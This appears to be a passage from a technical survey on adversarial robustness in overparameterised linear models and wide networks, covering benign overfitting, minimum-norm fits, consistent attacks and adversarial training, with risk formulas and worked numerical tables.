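Here ξ is label noise, u is independent measurement noise with variance one in each feature, and W is a p × d matrix with WᵀW = (p/d)I. This condition on W keeps the signal-to-noise ratio in the features constant. Apart from a difference in units, the weak-feature example is the case with one hidden variable and no label noise.

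The experiment uses d = 20, n = 200, ε = 0.1 and label noise with variance 0.1. Past the threshold, the standard risk of the minimum-norm fit falls steadily and becomes much lower than it was before the threshold. The ℓ2 adversarial risk does the same, whether the features are divided by √p or by √log p. The ℓ∞ adversarial risk grows linearly with p when the features are divided by √p, but stays roughly constant when they are divided by √log p.

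The best possible coefficients behave similarly, which shows that estimation error is not the main cause. They are β = W(I + WᵀW)⁻¹θ, with

$$\|\beta\|^2=\frac{p/d}{(1+p/d)^2}\,\|\theta\|^2,$$

and their standard risk is the label-noise variance plus ‖θ‖²/(1 + p/d). As p grows, the Euclidean norm falls as 1/√p and the ℓ1 norm levels off. If ‖θ‖ = 1 and the entries of W look roughly normal, the Gaussian formula gives these risks at ε = 0.1.

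| Risk of the best coefficients | p = 400 | p = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.148 | 0.110 |
| ℓ2 attack, features divided by √p | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| ℓ∞ attack, features divided by √p | 50 | 260 |
| ℓ∞ attack, features in their original units | 0.47 | 0.42 |

The last two rows describe the same predictor. In the original units, adding features helps even against the ℓ∞ attack, and the model remains far better than predicting zero, which has an error of 1.1. Accuracy and robustness conflict only when the attacker can change each feature by a larger amount relative to the feature's size. Otherwise, averaging many measurements protects against an attack on any one of them, and changing all of them by a tenth of a unit does limited harm.

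### Averaging several fits

As with random features, an ensemble's adversarial risk is never higher than the mean of its members' adversarial risks. For a fixed change Δ, the squared error (y − f(x + Δ))² is a convex function of the predictor f, meaning that its value for an average of predictors is at most the average of its values. The maximum of convex functions is convex, and so is an expected value of them. For m predictors this gives

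$$R^{\mathrm{adv}}\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m f_i\Big)\le\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m R^{\mathrm{adv}}(f_i).$$

The argument does not require linear predictors, and it works for any set of allowed changes. Ribeiro and Schön prove the linear case from their identity. They use the same convexity to fit models on attacked inputs, and *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) connects this method with minimum-norm interpolation.

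An ensemble is harder to attack because one change has to work against all its members at once. In linear regression, averaging predictions means averaging coefficient vectors, and the random parts of the vectors partly cancel. This reduces N as well as the variance in R. Averaging four full models from the example with a hundred features, each fitted to its own 40 examples, lowers R from 0.67 to 0.47 and N from 0.43 to 0.23. The adversarial risk at ε = 1 falls from about 1.95 to 1.21.

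Pooling the same 160 examples into one least-squares fit gives a much lower standard risk, 0.11, because the data then determine all 100 coefficients. The pooled fit also has a much longer coefficient vector, with N about 1.07. Its adversarial risk is lower than the ensemble's at ε = 0.1 (0.17 compared with 0.52) but higher at ε = 1 (1.72 compared with 1.21). Predicting zero gives a lower risk than either at ε = 1, 1.04.

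## Harmless overfitting that becomes harmful under attack

In the case with forty examples and a hundred independent features, the exact fit predicted poorly even without an attack. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) identifies other kinds of input for which an exact fit can predict almost as well as the true coefficients. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) proves that the length of such a fit's coefficient vector, and with it the damage from an ℓ2 attack, grows without limit as the sample grows.

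### How weak directions absorb noise

Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks for the directions after the k-th:

$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}s_i}{s_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}s_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}s_i^2}.$$

Both count the remaining directions, with a discount if their variances are unequal. For m directions of equal variance, both are m. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant. Up to constant factors, label noise then adds

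$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

to the standard risk. The first term is the usual cost of estimating k* coefficients from n examples, and the second comes from noise that the fit puts into the remaining directions. A separate bound limits the error from missed signal to a multiple of s₁‖β‖²√(r₀/n) when r₀ is at most n. Overfitting is benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all tend to zero as n grows. The theorem assumes that the inputs are a linear transformation of independent variables with light tails.

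Equal variances fail this test. With p much larger than n, the noise term n/p is small, but r₀ = p is too large, and the fit misses most of the signal. What works is a few strong directions that carry the signal and very many weak ones. Suppose that k directions have variance one and m weak directions have a total variance of V, shared equally. The conditions then reduce to

$$k\ll n,\qquad V\ll n\ll m.$$

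*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) analyses inputs of this form. A fixed spectrum with infinitely many directions allows harmless overfitting much more rarely. Variances of 1/(i ln²(i + 1)) allow it, but variances of 1/i² decay too fast.

To see where the noise goes, split the training inputs X into a strong part X₁ and a weak part X₂. Since m is much larger than n, the weak parts of different examples are nearly perpendicular, and each has squared length close to V. This means that X₂X₂ᵀ ≈ VI, and the minimum-norm fit becomes

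$$\hat\beta_1\approx(X_1^\top X_1+VI)^{-1}X_1^\top y,\qquad \hat\beta_2\approx\frac1V\,X_2^\top\big(y-X_1\hat\beta_1\big).$$

The strong coefficients are those of ridge regression with λ = V/n. The weak coefficients fit the residuals of that regression, which are mostly label noise. Each example's weak features are nearly orthogonal to those of the other examples, so the model can fit one example's noise without disturbing its fit to the others.

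The leftover has squared length of about nσ², so

$$\|\hat\beta_2\|^2\approx\frac{n\sigma^2}{V}.$$

A new input has variance of only V/m in each weak direction, so these coefficients add V/m times their squared length, or nσ²/m, to the standard risk. This is negligible if m is much larger than n.

### Large coefficients that normal inputs barely touch

The weak coefficients are harmless on normal inputs because those inputs hardly vary in any one weak direction. An ℓ2 attacker can move the input along these directions and change the prediction by ε‖β̂₂‖, or about εσ√(n/V). Barzilai and Shamir derive the same length for the noise-fitting coefficients, although they do not consider attacks. Recovering the signal requires V ≪ n, so this length grows without limit if the noise variance stays fixed.

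Hao and Zhang prove this for general spectra. They use a slightly different form of the benign condition, which takes into account how the true coefficients are spread over the directions. They also require the noise variance σ² to be much larger than the sum of the s_i beyond k*, divided by n. As n grows, the standard risk of the minimum-norm fit then tends to σ², but its adversarial risk, divided by ε², tends to infinity. The lower bound is a constant times

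$$\frac{\varepsilon^2 n\sigma^2}{\sum_{i>k^*}s_i}.$$

Adversarial risk here compares the prediction on the attacked input with the true function's value at the original input, without label noise. The true function is robust because its coefficient vector β has a fixed length ‖β‖, so an attack of size ε changes its output by at most ε‖β‖.

In the proof, the expected squared norm of the fit is a signal term plus σ² times the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. The many weak directions beyond k* contribute a part of XXᵀ whose n eigenvalues are all within a constant factor of the sum of the weak variances, which gives the bound.

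The next table uses k = 10 strong directions, V = 10, σ² = 1 and a true coefficient vector of length one within the strong directions. The number of weak directions grows as n²/10. The values come from the approximations above and the Gaussian formula for adversarial risk.

| n | Weak directions | Standard risk above σ² | Squared norm | Adversarial risk, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.020 | 101 | 3.65 |
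| 10,000 | 10 million | 0.002 | 1,001 | 16.1 |
| 100,000 | 1 billion | 0.0002 | 10,001 | 117 |

The true coefficients have an adversarial risk of 1.17 throughout, and predicting zero has a risk of 2. With 1,000 examples, the fit is already almost perfect on normal inputs but worse than predicting zero under attack.

The attack in the first row adds a perturbation of length 0.1 to a typical input of length 4.5. Spread over 100,000 weak coordinates, this shifts each by about 3% of its standard deviation. In a normal input, the contributions of the weak coordinates mostly cancel and move the prediction by about 0.1. The attacker gives every shift the same sign as its coefficient, so the contributions of the shifts add up and move the prediction by 1.

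Without label noise, the fitted coefficient vector is a projection of the true one and can't have a larger norm, so this divergence does not occur.

### What a ridge penalty can repair

An explicit penalty λ replaces V with V + nλ in the formulas for both sets of coefficients. In the first row of the table, a moderate penalty of λ = 0.1 reduces the squared norm from 101 to 1.6. It also reduces the adversarial risk from 3.65 to 1.24, which is close to the adversarial risk of the true coefficients. The standard risk above σ² falls slightly, from 0.020 to 0.018.

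Hao and Zhang nevertheless prove a trade-off for ridge regression, under a further condition that this example does not satisfy. Roughly, the variances s_i and the true coefficients must not fall off too quickly, and the noise must not be too large relative to the signal. They acknowledge that when the fall-off is rapid, fitting only the first few directions can be both accurate and robust, but note that an analyst may not know how many directions to keep.

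Under the extra condition, their theorem says that for every penalty,

$$\frac{\text{excess risk with penalty }\lambda}{\|\beta\|^2\times\text{excess risk without penalty}}+\frac{\text{adversarial risk}}{\varepsilon^2}\to\infty,$$

where the excess risk is the standard risk minus σ². Hao and Zhang describe this as meaning that the two risks cannot both be small. However, the first term is a ratio to an excess risk that itself tends to zero. The theorem rules out a robust ridge fit that converges as fast as the minimum-norm fit, but not one that converges more slowly.

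The paper's first example has such a fit. The variances are i^{−(1+1/√n)}, the squared true coefficients are 1/(i log²(i + 1)), and the noise variance is n^{−1/4}. Without a penalty, the squared norm grows at least in proportion to n^{1/4}. With a ridge penalty of λ = n^{−1/8}, the noise adds at most about n^{−1/2} to the squared norm, and the excess risk still tends to zero. Ridge regression converges more slowly here, but the loss in accuracy is small for a large enough sample.

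### Wide networks close to their starting weights

A very wide network can fit its training data while each weight moves only slightly. In this case, called the tangent-kernel regime, the network's output is nearly a linear function of the changes in the weights, and gradient descent finds the smallest change that fits the data. Bartlett and colleagues point out that their theorem does not apply directly to this regime, because the features, which are derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, are not a linear transformation of independent variables.

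Hao and Zhang handle a two-layer network with ReLU units by making the inputs very high-dimensional. The input dimension D must grow faster than both the number of examples n and the total input variance ℓ, and the width must grow faster than D². The true function has to be a network of the same linearised kind, close to the starting weights. With constant label noise and a slowly decaying spectrum, the excess risk tends to zero, while the adversarial risk is at least a constant times

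$$\varepsilon^2\sigma^2\,\frac{n\sum_{i>k^*}s_i}{\ell^2}.$$

When the weak directions hold most of the variance, this is about ε²σ²n/ℓ, the same form as for linear regression. The forms match because, in these dimensions, the matrix of inner products between the network's features is close to a multiple of XXᵀ + 0.68ℓI, plus a constant in every entry. The network therefore behaves like linear regression on the inputs with a built-in ridge penalty. The proof measures an attack by the squared gradient of the network's output, a first-order approximation for small changes.

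Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, object that such assumptions effectively reduce the network to a linear model. They instead keep the input dimension D fixed, draw inputs from the unit cube with a density bounded above and below, and let the true function be any function with α square-integrable derivatives, within a bound on their size. (Fractional values of α are allowed.) The lowest worst-case adversarial risk that any method can guarantee over this class is, up to constants,

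$$\varepsilon^{2\min(1,\alpha)}+n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+D)}.$$

Like Hao and Zhang, they measure risk by comparing the prediction with the true function's value at the original input. The first term is unavoidable because the true function changes within the attack radius. The second is the usual error of estimating a smooth function from n noisy examples. With a suitable method, an attack therefore adds no more to the risk than the change in the true function within that radius.

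For α above D/2, Hou and colleagues prove that a wide network trained by gradient descent in continuous time reaches this rate if training stops at time n^{(D+1)/(2α+D)}. Early stopping acts like a ridge penalty of about one over the training time and keeps the fitted function smooth.

If the network is trained until it fits every label, its adversarial risk is at least a constant times log(nεᴰ), provided that the noise is normal, the true function is bounded and nεᴰ tends to infinity. Here nεᴰ is roughly the number of training examples within the attacker's reach. Because the network fits every noisy label, the attacker can move the input to whichever of these examples has the largest noise. The largest of 100 normal noise values is typically about 2.7 standard deviations in size, and the largest of 10,000 is about 4. The square of this maximum grows like the logarithm of the number of examples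 in reach.

The same lower bound holds before the fit is exact, from time n^{6/D+1} onwards. With D = 1 and α = 1, the recommended stopping time is n^{2/3}, but the proof of harm covers only times from n⁷ onwards.

In fixed dimension, exact fitting with the ordinary tangent kernel is not generally benign. Hou and colleagues therefore also consider a kernel that Haas and colleagues designed to make exact fitting benign by adding a very narrow spike to the tangent kernel. The fitted function follows the smooth true function almost everywhere, but jumps to the noisy label in a tiny neighbourhood of each training point. A random test input almost never lands on a spike, so the standard risk converges, but an attacker can move the input onto one. The same logarithmic lower bound applies to this kernel.

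Hou and colleagues ran the exact kernel equations on a one-dimensional sine curve, a five-dimensional synthetic problem and a diabetes dataset with ten input variables. In all three, the adversarial risk fell with training time and then rose. It kept climbing steeply on the sine curve and levelled off at a high value on the other two problems. The error without an attack had the same U shape, so these experiments show ordinary overfitting together with the added harm from attacks. To try to reduce the risk, they averaged predictions over randomly shifted copies of each input after discarding extreme values. This kept the risk stable on the sine curve but worked poorly on the other two problems.

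### Predictions that are most sensitive near training points

Spikes can also appear without label noise. *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model* (Narang, Muthukumar and Sahai, 2021) studies a classifier with a single input between −1 and 1. The classifier "lifts" this input to p features, a constant and many sine and cosine waves, and fits a linear model to them. The attacker can change the features only through the input, which makes it much weaker than one who can shift each of a hundred thousand coordinates.

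The n training inputs are evenly spaced, and every label is +1. The true function is the constant 1, which the model can represent exactly. But about N = p/(2n) waves, called aliases, also equal 1 at every training input and differ from the constant only in between. Because the aliases fit the data as well as the constant does, the analyst gives the constant a larger weight, p·n^{−q}, compared with about 1 for each wave, so using the constant adds less to the norm that the fit minimises. A larger q means a weaker preference for the constant.

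The minimum-norm fit splits the value 1 between the constant and its aliases in proportion to their weights. At distance u from a training input, the fitted function is

$$\hat f(u)=w+(1-w)\,\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(jn\pi u),\qquad w\approx\frac1{1+n^{q-1}}.$$

The average of the cosines is 1 at each training input and close to zero over most of the space between them, but it dips to −0.22 at a distance of about 3/p from each input. The fitted function is therefore about w almost everywhere, and it is negative in the dips if w is below about 0.18.

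For q = 1.5, this happens with 22 or more examples. With 100 examples and many more features, the fit is about 0.09 over most of the interval and about −0.11 at the bottom of the dips. The true value is 1, so the regression is poor, but used as a classifier it gives the right sign except in the narrow dips. However, every input lies within 1/n of a training input, so an attacker who can move an input that far can always cause a wrong answer.

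Narang and colleagues call this concentration of sensitivity around the training inputs "spatial localisation". Let p = nᶜ with c > 1. If q < 1, the share w tends to one, and regression, classification and classification under attack all succeed. If q is between 1 and c, the ordinary classification error tends to zero while the error under attacks of radius 1/n tends to one. Because the aliases harm predictions only in a very small region, classification works even for values of q above (c + 1)/2, where it fails with independent features.

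The attack also works when training inputs are placed randomly. In simulations, the error under attack approached 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, because the other 37% of test inputs had no training input within reach. Polynomial features produced similar dips.

In another version, each feature is a random mixture of all the waves, so the constant makes up only a small part of each feature. This model shows double descent as the number of mixtures grows. With 40 training examples, the error under attack also fell once the number of mixtures passed the threshold, approaching the limit set by the original wave model. For q between 1 and c, the original model becomes completely vulnerable as n grows. When there were fewer mixtures than waves, adversarial inputs still existed but were no longer concentrated near the training inputs.

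### More features, more data and the attack radius

The divergence that Hao and Zhang prove is consistent with the latent-space model, in which adding features lowered the risk under ℓ2 attacks. That model also has a few strong directions and many weak ones, and overfitting in it is benign when the number of hidden variables is much smaller than n and n is much smaller than p. The difference is that n stays fixed in the latent-space model while p grows. Each new feature adds measurement noise of variance one, so V is about p, and the noise part of the squared norm is about nσ²/p. Dividing the features by √p keeps V near one and the noise part near nσ² for any p. The second descent in the number of features can therefore persist under ℓ2 attacks, even though more data at a fixed V makes the same kind of fit more vulnerable.

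The damage can diverge even when the attack radius shrinks. In the example with strong and weak directions, the squared damage from the noise-fitting coefficients equals the noise variance at ε = √(V/n), which tends to zero. If the radius shrinks more slowly than this, the damage still grows without limit. The attacker's ability to move as far in weak directions as in strong ones matters more than a fixed radius. If the limit in each direction were proportional to the standard deviation of the inputs along it, with a fixed limit on the combined size, the weak coefficients would do almost as little damage under attack as they do on normal inputs.

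In the fixed-dimensional result of Hou and colleagues, the attacker must be able to reach training examples, so with n examples in D dimensions the attack radius has to shrink more slowly than n^{−1/D}. With a million examples, this scale is 0.001 of the cube's side for D = 2 but 0.87 for D = 100, so the bound is of little use for small attacks on high-dimensional inputs. In linear regression with many weak directions, however, the attacker uses one direction for all inputs and doesn't need to come near any training example.

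Minimising a different norm does not by itself avoid the problem. Barzilai and Shamir extend benign overfitting to fits that minimise other norms, because training methods such as Adam favour such fits. Their derivation implies that the chosen norm of the noise-fitting coefficients again grows without limit, which makes the fit vulnerable to attacks measured in the matching dual norm. For the ℓ1 norm, benign overfitting itself can fail, since the excess risk can grow at least as fast as log n when the inputs are random signs with suitable scales.

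Classification is less vulnerable than regression because an attack has to change the sign of the output, not just its size. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved that linear classifiers trained on attacked inputs can fit noisy labels and still come close to the best possible adversarial risk if the attacks are moderate. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, and Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, extend such results to neural networks under further assumptions about the data. For ordinary training, *How benign is benign overfitting?* identifies label noise as one cause of vulnerability. It also finds mislabelled images in the standard datasets MNIST and CIFAR, but removing them was not enough to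 make the networks robust.

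## Interpolation without label noise

In benign overfitting, a fit becomes vulnerable by absorbing label noise. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) shows that an exact fit to clean labels is often vulnerable too, even with far more features than examples.

### Consistent and inconsistent attacks

Adversarial risk, as defined so far, uses the original label even if the attack changes the true answer. Donhauser and colleagues distinguish consistent attacks, which leave the true answer unchanged, from inconsistent attacks, which may change it. For a linear rule with coefficients β, they enforce consistency by allowing only input changes Δ with Δᵀβ = 0.

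Suppose the true class of a two-dimensional input is the sign of x₁, and an attacker can move the input a distance of 0.3. The input (0.2, 0) has class +1. If the attacker moves it to (−0.1, 0), the perfect classifier outputs −1. This is correct for the new input, but an evaluation that keeps the old label counts it as an error. A consistent attacker can change only x₂, so the perfect classifier makes no errors.

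Now let the fitted classifier be the sign of x₁ + 0.5x₂. It classifies (0.1, 0) correctly. Lowering x₂ by 0.3 changes the score to −0.05, so the prediction flips to −1 although the true class is still +1. The error comes from the weight on x₂, which has nothing to do with the class.

The condition Δᵀβ = 0 is stricter than requiring the true class to stay the same. At (0.2, 0), a consistent attacker can lower the score only to 0.05. Lowering x₁ by 0.1 and x₂ by 0.25 would flip the prediction without changing the true class, but the condition forbids any change in x₁. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) use the same condition in *On the existence of consistent adversarial attacks in high-dimensional linear classification* and note that their error measures are therefore lower bounds on the vulnerability to class-preserving attacks. In Donhauser's online replies to reviewers, one reviewer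 objects that the condition suits linear rules and that it is unclear how to extend it to others.

### Why a penalty helps when there is no noise

In the regression model, the features are independent and standard normal, and the labels are exactly xᵀβ with ‖β‖ = 1. The fit uses all the features; any left out would act as noise, as in the weak-feature models. Donhauser and colleagues fit β̂ by ridge regression and let n and p grow at a fixed ratio γ = p/n.

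A consistent ℓ2 attacker can exploit only the part of β̂ that is perpendicular to β. If N_⊥ is the squared length of that part, the adversarial risk is

$$R^{\mathrm{adv}}=R+\varepsilon^2N_\perp+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\varepsilon\sqrt{R\,N_\perp}.$$

This is the earlier formula for Gaussian inputs with N_⊥ in place of the full squared norm. The theorem of Donhauser and colleagues gives the limits of R and N_⊥ for any penalty and noise level. Without noise, they simplify to

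$$R=\frac{(1-\kappa)^2}{1-\gamma\kappa^2},\qquad N_\perp=\gamma\kappa^2R,\qquad \kappa=\frac{1+\gamma+\lambda-\sqrt{(1+\gamma+\lambda)^2-4\gamma}}{2\gamma},$$

where κ is the component of the fit along β. As the penalty goes to zero with γ > 1, κ tends to 1/γ, R to 1 − 1/γ, and N_⊥ to (1/γ)(1 − 1/γ).

A penalty helps for a geometric reason. Without noise, the minimum-norm fit is the point closest to β in the span of the training inputs. A ridge penalty moves the fit by some vector δ within that span. The error of the minimum-norm fit is perpendicular to the span, so by Pythagoras the standard risk rises by exactly ‖δ‖². Any penalty therefore increases the standard risk, but for small λ the increase is only proportional to λ².

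The same error splits into a part along β, with squared length (1 − κ)², and the perpendicular part N_⊥. For small λ, the first part rises by about 2λ/γ² and the second falls by the same amount, so the changes cancel in the standard risk. The attack adds weight only to N_⊥, so the adversarial risk falls in proportion to λ. Donhauser and colleagues describe this trade-off for strong enough attacks, but their formulas imply that some positive penalty helps for all ε > 0 and γ > 1. The argument also applies to gradient descent that starts from zero and stops slightly early, because its path stays within the same space.

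The table gives the limits for ε = 0.4, the radius that Donhauser and colleagues use in their plots. The last three columns use the penalty that minimises the adversarial risk.

| p/n | Standard risk, no penalty | Adversarial risk, no penalty | Best λ | Standard risk, best λ | Adversarial risk, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.02 | 3.6 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
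| 8 | 0.88 | 1.09 | about 60 | 0.97 | 0.999 |

Always predicting zero gives a risk of 1. Under attack, the minimum-norm fit has a higher risk than this once p exceeds about 3.6n. At p = 8n, the best penalty shrinks the fit to almost nothing, and beyond about 9.8n no ridge fit beats predicting zero. So for large p, the penalty helps mainly by shrinking the model's predictions toward zero.

Without label noise, there is no useful second descent. When p ≤ n, the fit recovers β exactly and has zero risk under any consistent attack. Past the interpolation threshold, the standard risk only rises, while the adversarial risk rises to about 1.10 near p = 12n and then falls back toward 1.

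A penalty helps more when the labels are noisy. At p = 4n with σ² = 0.2, the best penalty lowers the adversarial risk by 0.17, from 1.15 to 0.98, when errors are measured against the noiseless value. Without noise, the reduction is 0.06. Simulations by Donhauser and colleagues with 1,000 training examples agree closely with the theory in both cases.

A small penalty also helps against unrestricted ℓ2 attacks, not just consistent ones, because it shortens the whole coefficient vector. The result does not depend on the direction of β, so it applies equally to one strong feature and to many weak ones.

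The harm comes from the particular exact fit that minimum-norm regression selects, not from exact fitting itself. The true coefficient vector also fits every noise-free label exactly, and no consistent attack can harm it.

### Maximum-margin classification

For classification, Donhauser and colleagues use adversarial training, which fits a model to the worst-case altered versions of its training inputs. In noise-free regression this would defeat the purpose of the comparison, because training on inconsistent attacks makes an exact fit impossible and training on consistent ones reveals the direction of β. A classifier only has to get the sign right, so with enough features it can still fit every attacked training input.

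The features are again standard normal, and the class y is the sign of x₁. The other p − 1 features are irrelevant. The coefficients minimise the logistic loss with a ridge penalty,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\log\!\Big(1+e^{-y_i(x_i+\Delta)^\top\hat\beta}\Big)+\lambda\|\hat\beta\|^2.$$

Once the model classifies every attacked input correctly, scaling up β̂ reduces the loss further. As λ goes to zero, the length of β̂ therefore grows without limit, but its direction settles on the maximum-margin solution. For consistent attacks, this direction maximises

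$$\min_i\frac{y_ix_i^\top\hat\beta-\varepsilon\|\hat\beta_\perp\|_1}{\|\hat\beta\|},$$

where β̂_⊥ is β̂ without its first entry. Gradient descent without a penalty approaches the maximum-margin direction too, if it runs long enough.

With 1,000 examples, 8,000 features and ε = 0.1, both a ridge penalty and early stopping gave lower error than the maximum-margin solution, on standard as well as attacked inputs. According to *Maximizing the robust margin provably overfits on noiseless data*, a poster on the same experiments, the best classifiers did not fit all the attacked training inputs.

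These runs used inconsistent attacks in training, which may have introduced noise indirectly. About 8% of the inputs lie within 0.1 of the true boundary, so an attack can move them across it without changing their labels. But training on consistent attacks gave similar results. Donhauser and colleagues also derive the limiting errors for both kinds of training, with ε shrinking as 1/√p, and a positive penalty is again better in theory.

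These limits come from an optimisation problem that is hard to interpret. Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that the penalty works by making the coefficients sparser, and their simulations support this. A strong penalty keeps the coefficients small, and the logistic loss is nearly linear for small coefficients. The fit then maximises the average of yᵢxᵢᵀβ̂, minus ε‖β̂_⊥‖₁, subject to the penalty on length. An irrelevant feature gets a nonzero coefficient only if its average product with the labels exceeds ε in size. With 1,000 examples, this average has a standard deviation of 0.032, so only about 13 of the 7,999 irrelevant features get a nonzero coefficient when ε is 0.1. For the relevant feature, the average is about 0.8.

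The maximum-margin solution depends on the hardest examples instead. Among 1,000 examples, the smallest |x₁| is typically around 0.001, so the true classifier has a tiny margin. A classifier that spreads weight over thousands of irrelevant features can have a larger margin, because those features are almost enough to identify each example individually.

This spread greatly helps an ℓ∞ attacker. If the cosine of the angle between β̂ and β is 0.9, the error without an attack is 14%. When the component of β̂ orthogonal to β lies on a single irrelevant feature, a consistent attack with ε = 0.1 raises the error to about 16%. The same attack makes almost every answer wrong when that component is spread evenly over 7,999 irrelevant features.

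Donhauser and colleagues also found that adding label noise can make a classifier more robust. When they flipped enough training labels to make an exact fit impossible, the unpenalised classifier had a lower adversarial error than the maximum-margin solution trained on clean labels. They do not recommend this, because a tuned ridge penalty did better at every noise level they tried.

The benefit of a penalty depends on the attack and the signal. Training on ℓ∞ attacks favours sparse coefficients, which suits this signal because the true rule uses a single feature. When Donhauser and colleagues trained on ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.5, a penalty made almost no difference. They had expected this, because ℓ2 attacks mainly penalise the length of β̂, and a classifier's errors don't depend on that length. They also saw no overfitting after ordinary training, but for p > n the error under ℓ∞ attacks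 was already at its maximum.

Clarysse, Hoerrmann and Yang prove in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that, for a class of perceptible attacks, adversarial training can lower robust accuracy in noise-free linear classification with few examples.

### Small networks on cleaned images

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) had found that hardly any remedy for overfitting in adversarial training beat early stopping. To test whether label noise caused this overfitting, Donhauser and colleagues used MNIST images of handwritten 1s and 3s. They trained networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden units on the full training set, then discarded every image that at least one network had not fitted after 100 passes through the data. This should remove most mislabelled or ambiguous digits.

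Donhauser and colleagues took 2,000 of the remaining images and trained networks with one hidden layer on them by ordinary stochastic gradient descent. They measured accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, which they approximated with ten optimisation steps per test image. For widths up to 10,000, the best network reached during training was more robust than the final one. The gains they plot are at most about five percentage points.

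This is weaker evidence than the regression theorem. The comparison uses the moment with the highest test accuracy, so the gain can never be negative, and chance fluctuations alone would produce a small gain. The cleaning procedure may also leave some noise behind.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) identifies settings in which gradient training of two-layer ReLU networks leads to networks that small ℓ2 attacks can fool, even though there are robust networks that classify all the training data correctly. This again points to the selection of a particular fit, since gradient training's preference for large margins leads it to the vulnerable networks.

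### Consistent attacks and model size

Vilucchio and colleagues work out when a consistent attack can flip a linear classifier's answer. For an ℓ2 attack, the condition is

$$\varepsilon\|\hat\beta_\perp\|\ge|x^\top\hat\beta|.$$

The better the fit aligns with β, the larger the attack must be. As before, the effect of dimension depends on the units. If normal inputs have typical length one, the cosine between β̂ and β is 0.5, and ε = 0.1, the attacker can flip 22% of answers when there are 10 features and 99% when there are 1,000.

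The analysis uses three error measures. The robust error allows any attack within the radius. The consistent robust error allows only consistent attacks and counts every input that the model gets wrong, with or without an attack. The consistent boundary error counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. In the two-dimensional example, the fitted classifier already gets (0.1, −0.4) wrong, so this input adds to the consistent robust error but not to the boundary error.

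Vilucchio and colleagues study model size by adapting the latent-space model to classification, with d hidden variables and p noisy features. The attacker changes the hidden variables, which in turn changes the features. The researchers train the classifier adversarially, using the best ridge penalty and training radius for each model size.

Over the plotted range, the robust error and the boundary error stay roughly constant or rise slightly as p/n grows, while the consistent robust error falls. These trends are compatible because a larger model classifies more inputs correctly before any attack, which lowers the consistent robust error, but an attacker can overturn more of those correct answers. The 2025 version of the paper concluded that vulnerability to consistent attacks grows with overparameterisation. In a later version, the conclusion depends on the error measure and the size of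 the model.

As p/n tends to infinity with n/d fixed, both trends for consistent attacks reverse, so the consistent robust error rises and the boundary error falls. The formulas for this limit also imply that the standard error rises toward one half, so the classifier approaches random guessing. The falling boundary error therefore doesn't indicate robustness, because the classifier makes fewer correct predictions that an attack could change.

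Vilucchio and colleagues repeated the experiment with a two-layer ReLU network of 256 hidden units. The data had 1,000 hidden variables, and the number of features p ranged from 1,000 to 16,000. With ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.05, the robust and boundary errors rose with p and the consistent robust error fell, as in the linear model over its plotted range. They varied only the number of inputs to the network, so the experiment does not test the effect of adding hidden units. In tests with images of digits and footwear, the boundary error rose with p, while the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of training data.

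## Linear regression trained on attacked inputs

In the regression cases so far, the attacker acted only after an ordinary fit. Adversarial training instead chooses the coefficients that do best when every training input is attacked:

$$\min_\beta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\Delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y_i-(x_i+\Delta_i)^\top\beta\big)^2 .$$

This is a min-max problem, and for neural networks the inner maximum is hard to compute. For a linear model, the identity for the worst squared error gives it directly. With rᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ, the problem becomes

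$$\min_\beta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\big)^2 .$$

Like the adversarial risk, this objective is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Expanding the square gives the mean squared training error, plus ε²‖β‖_*², plus 2ε‖β‖_* times the mean absolute training error. The last term makes adversarial training an unusual kind of regularisation, because its penalty on ‖β‖_* weakens as the model fits the training data better.

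### The best possible trade-off

Suppose first that data are unlimited. For independent standard normal features and ℓ2 attacks, Javanmard and colleagues minimise w times the standard risk plus the adversarial risk, for every weight w ≥ 0. The solution is β/(1 + g), where

$$g=\frac{\varepsilon^2+\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\varepsilon a}{1+w+\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\varepsilon/a},\qquad a=\frac{\sqrt R}{\|\hat\beta\|}.$$

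The ratio a depends on the solution, so the two equations must be solved together. Varying w traces a curve of risk pairs that no linear predictor can beat.

When ‖β‖² = σ² = 1 and ε = 0.5, the true coefficients have a standard risk of 1.00 and an adversarial risk of 2.05. Multiplying them by about 0.52 gives the lowest possible adversarial risk, 1.76, but raises the standard risk to 1.23. Multiplying them by 0.75 instead achieves almost four fifths of that reduction in adversarial risk, with just over a quarter of the increase in standard risk.

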